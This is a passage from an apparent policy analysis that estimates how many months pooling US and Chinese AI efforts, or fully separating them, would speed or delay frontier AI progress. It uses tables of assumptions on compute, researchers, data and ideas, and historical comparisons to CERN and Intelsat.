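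Pooling also kept European physics going when costs rose. The United States cancelled its own larger collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider a year later and finished it four years late. This is the strongest historical argument for pooling, but it applies only when no single member will pay. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly ten times what the Large Hadron Collider cost.

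Intelsat, the satellite network that Forethought takes as its model, was much quicker. Countries signed the first agreement in August 1964, the first satellite flew in April 1965, and the network covered the world by July 1969. The American company Comsat held 61% of the votes and had ordered the first satellite before the agreement. Intelsat was fast partly because other countries joined a project that was already under way and let one member run it.

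### A combined estimate

The table combines the earlier estimates for each input. It shows how many months sooner (+) or later (−) the frontier would arrive in three other cases than under the present division. In every case the leading project already has all the American chips and researchers, so the estimates exclude the gain from merging American companies.

| Case | Compute | Researchers | Data | Incoming ideas | Total |
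|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling without friction | +0.5 to +1.6 | +0.3 to +0.6 | 0 to +0.4 | +0.1 to +0.5 | +0.9 to +3.1 |
| Pooling with a year lost to setting up | −6.6 to +1.6 | −4.6 to −4.3 | 0 to +0.4 | +0.1 to +0.5 | −11.1 to −1.8 |
| Complete separation | −0.5 to +0.4 | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.2 to 0 | −2.0 to −0.1 | −3.5 to +0.1 |

Each figure depends on an assumption.

| Input | Lower figure | Higher figure |
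|---|---|---|
| Pooling: compute | Two-fifths of China's chips are useful, adding 6% | China's share of world compute grows, and its chips add 20% |
| Pooling: researchers | Published work already brings three-quarters of what Chinese researchers could add | Published work brings half |
| Pooling: data | The leader can already get equivalent data | Chinese factory and user data make training 10% more efficient |
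| Pooling: ideas | 5% of the leader's progress in methods comes from China and arrives three months sooner | 20% comes from China and arrives six months sooner |
| Separation: compute | Chipmakers invest less without Chinese customers, and the leader has 5% fewer chips | The leader gets 5% more chips because China can't use them |
| Separation: researchers | The leader's workforce is 30% smaller than it would have been | It is 10% smaller |
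| Separation: data | Training is 5% less efficient | No loss |
| Separation: ideas | The leader loses 20% of its progress in methods and takes 24 months to find each idea alone | It loses 5% and takes six months |

Extra chips help in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. Under the exponents in the research equation, a project with 20% more chips eventually also has methods that are 20% more efficient. Each effect is worth 0.8 months, which gives the 1.6 months in the table. By the same equation, China's researchers would contribute 1.1 months in total, though American laboratories already get part of that from papers. The gains from extra experiments and researchers would take several years to arrive in full.

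The data figures are the weakest. Nobody has published a test of how much Chinese industrial data would improve a frontier model, so the 10% is a guess.

The lost year has a larger effect than everything else in the table. At the assumed growth rates, a year without new chips sets progress back 7.1 months, and a year without research sets it back 4.9. The lower estimate assumes that both stop, and the higher estimate assumes that research stops but new chips keep arriving. Some of the lost research would be easy to make up later.

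A year of setup is only an illustration. The Genesis Mission took eight months just to choose its first projects, and ITER's members took 21 years to go from the first summit to a signed agreement. Setup could also take longer if the project tried to scale up its compute sharply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between starting a project and releasing a product grows with the amount of compute.

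The laboratories would lose little time during a year of negotiations if they kept training models until the joint project was ready, as Intelsat's main member kept working on its satellite. But a complete halt of one to three months, while staff moved and engineers combined their software, would cancel the whole gain from pooling.

Pooling could also reduce spending. If the end of the rivalry with China led the project to buy a fifth less compute, smaller training runs alone would set it back by about a month. The assumed growth rate of compute matters less. The *Compute Forecast* behind the AI 2027 scenario projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, instead of the fivefold assumed here. At that slower rate, each gain from frictionless pooling would be about 17% larger.

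Of the assumptions about what each country would contribute, the one about China's compute affects the estimate most. If China had as much compute as the United States, pooling would double the project's chips, and the gain from compute would rise from 0.5–1.6 months to 6.1 months. The total gain would be 6.5 to 7.6 months, assuming no friction. Separation would probably also delay the frontier more, because Chinese laboratories with that many chips would make more discoveries. If half of the leader's progress in methods came from China and the leader took a year to find each idea alone, losing those ideas would delay the frontier by two and a half months.

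How China reached equality would also matter. Suppose China bought chips that American companies would otherwise have used, so that each country had 41% of the world's compute and their combined share stayed at today's 82%. A joint project would be no larger than one formed today, but an American project working alone would be much smaller than one today. Much of the six-month gain from pooling would then only make up for chips the American side had lost. If China instead made the extra chips itself, the world would have more compute, and a joint project would be larger than any the two countries could build now.

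China is unlikely to make that many chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, they would provide only about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's output.
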